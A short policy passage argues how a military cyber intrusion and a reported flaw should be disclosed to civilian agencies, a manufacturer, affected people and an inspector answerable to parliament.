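The army will be tempted to withhold too much. It should be allowed to leave a field blank only if it marks the field as withheld and gives a general reason. A security-cleared judge from outside the ministry could then review the decision within a week and order disclosure to the relevant overseer. The technician would also need legal protection of the kind the House proposes, in case a superior did not want to file a report at all.

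The cyber agency can warn civilian users about the flaw without saying who reported it, but if only the army flies that version, any public warning will point to the army. In that case the agency should tell only the manufacturer and wait until a patch is ready before warning the public. People in the stolen footage may also have to wait to be warned. If they live abroad, the domestic data protection authority might have no power to help them, and the army and its inspector would decide whether to warn them.

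The report would do nothing about an intrusion that nobody noticed. It would also work badly if the inspector belonged to the squadron's own chain of command, since the only person who saw everything would then have a reason to play down an intrusion. An inspector who reported to parliament would be better. Parliament would have to pass a law in any case, because defence exclusions otherwise allow the army to tell the civilian offices nothing.
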